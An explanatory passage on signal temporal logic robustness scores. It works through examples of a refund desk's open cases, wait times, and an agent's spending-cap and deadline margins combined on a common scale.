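*Signal temporal logic* applies temporal operators to numerical signals, such as a temperature or the number of open cases. Its *robustness score* measures the margin by which a formula holds or fails. For open ≤ 10, the margin at each step is 10 minus the number of open cases. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two margins, and "or" takes the larger. G takes the lowest margin from the current step onwards, and F takes the highest. If the score is positive, the run satisfies the formula, and if it is negative, the run violates it. If the score is 0, the run may or may not satisfy the formula.

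The robustness score is a quantitative property, so the hierarchy applies to it. For the refund desk with 10 places, the margin is the number of free places. The scores of G(open ≤ 10), F(open ≤ 10), GF(open ≤ 10) and FG(open ≤ 10) are therefore 2, 10, 7 and 5, the Inf, Sup, LimSup and LimInf values in the earlier table.

Robustness measures how large the worst breach is, but not how long it lasts or how often it happens. A desk that reaches 13 open cases once and a desk that stays at 13 forever both score −3 on G(open ≤ 10). An average would distinguish them, but the standard robustness rules use only the smallest or largest margin.

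The score also depends on how the shop writes the rule. If G(request → F≤10 answer) uses only true-or-false events, an answer after 3 steps and one after 10 count the same. If the shop records the current wait as a signal and writes G(wait ≤ 10), waits of 3, 5 and 8 give a score of 2, which is 10 minus the longest wait.

Rules about different quantities need a common scale. Suppose an agent stays 40 euros below its spending cap and finishes 2 steps before its deadline. The combined score is the smaller margin, 2, so the deadline determines it. If the shop records money in thousands of euros, the spending margin becomes 0.04, and the spending cap determines the score instead.
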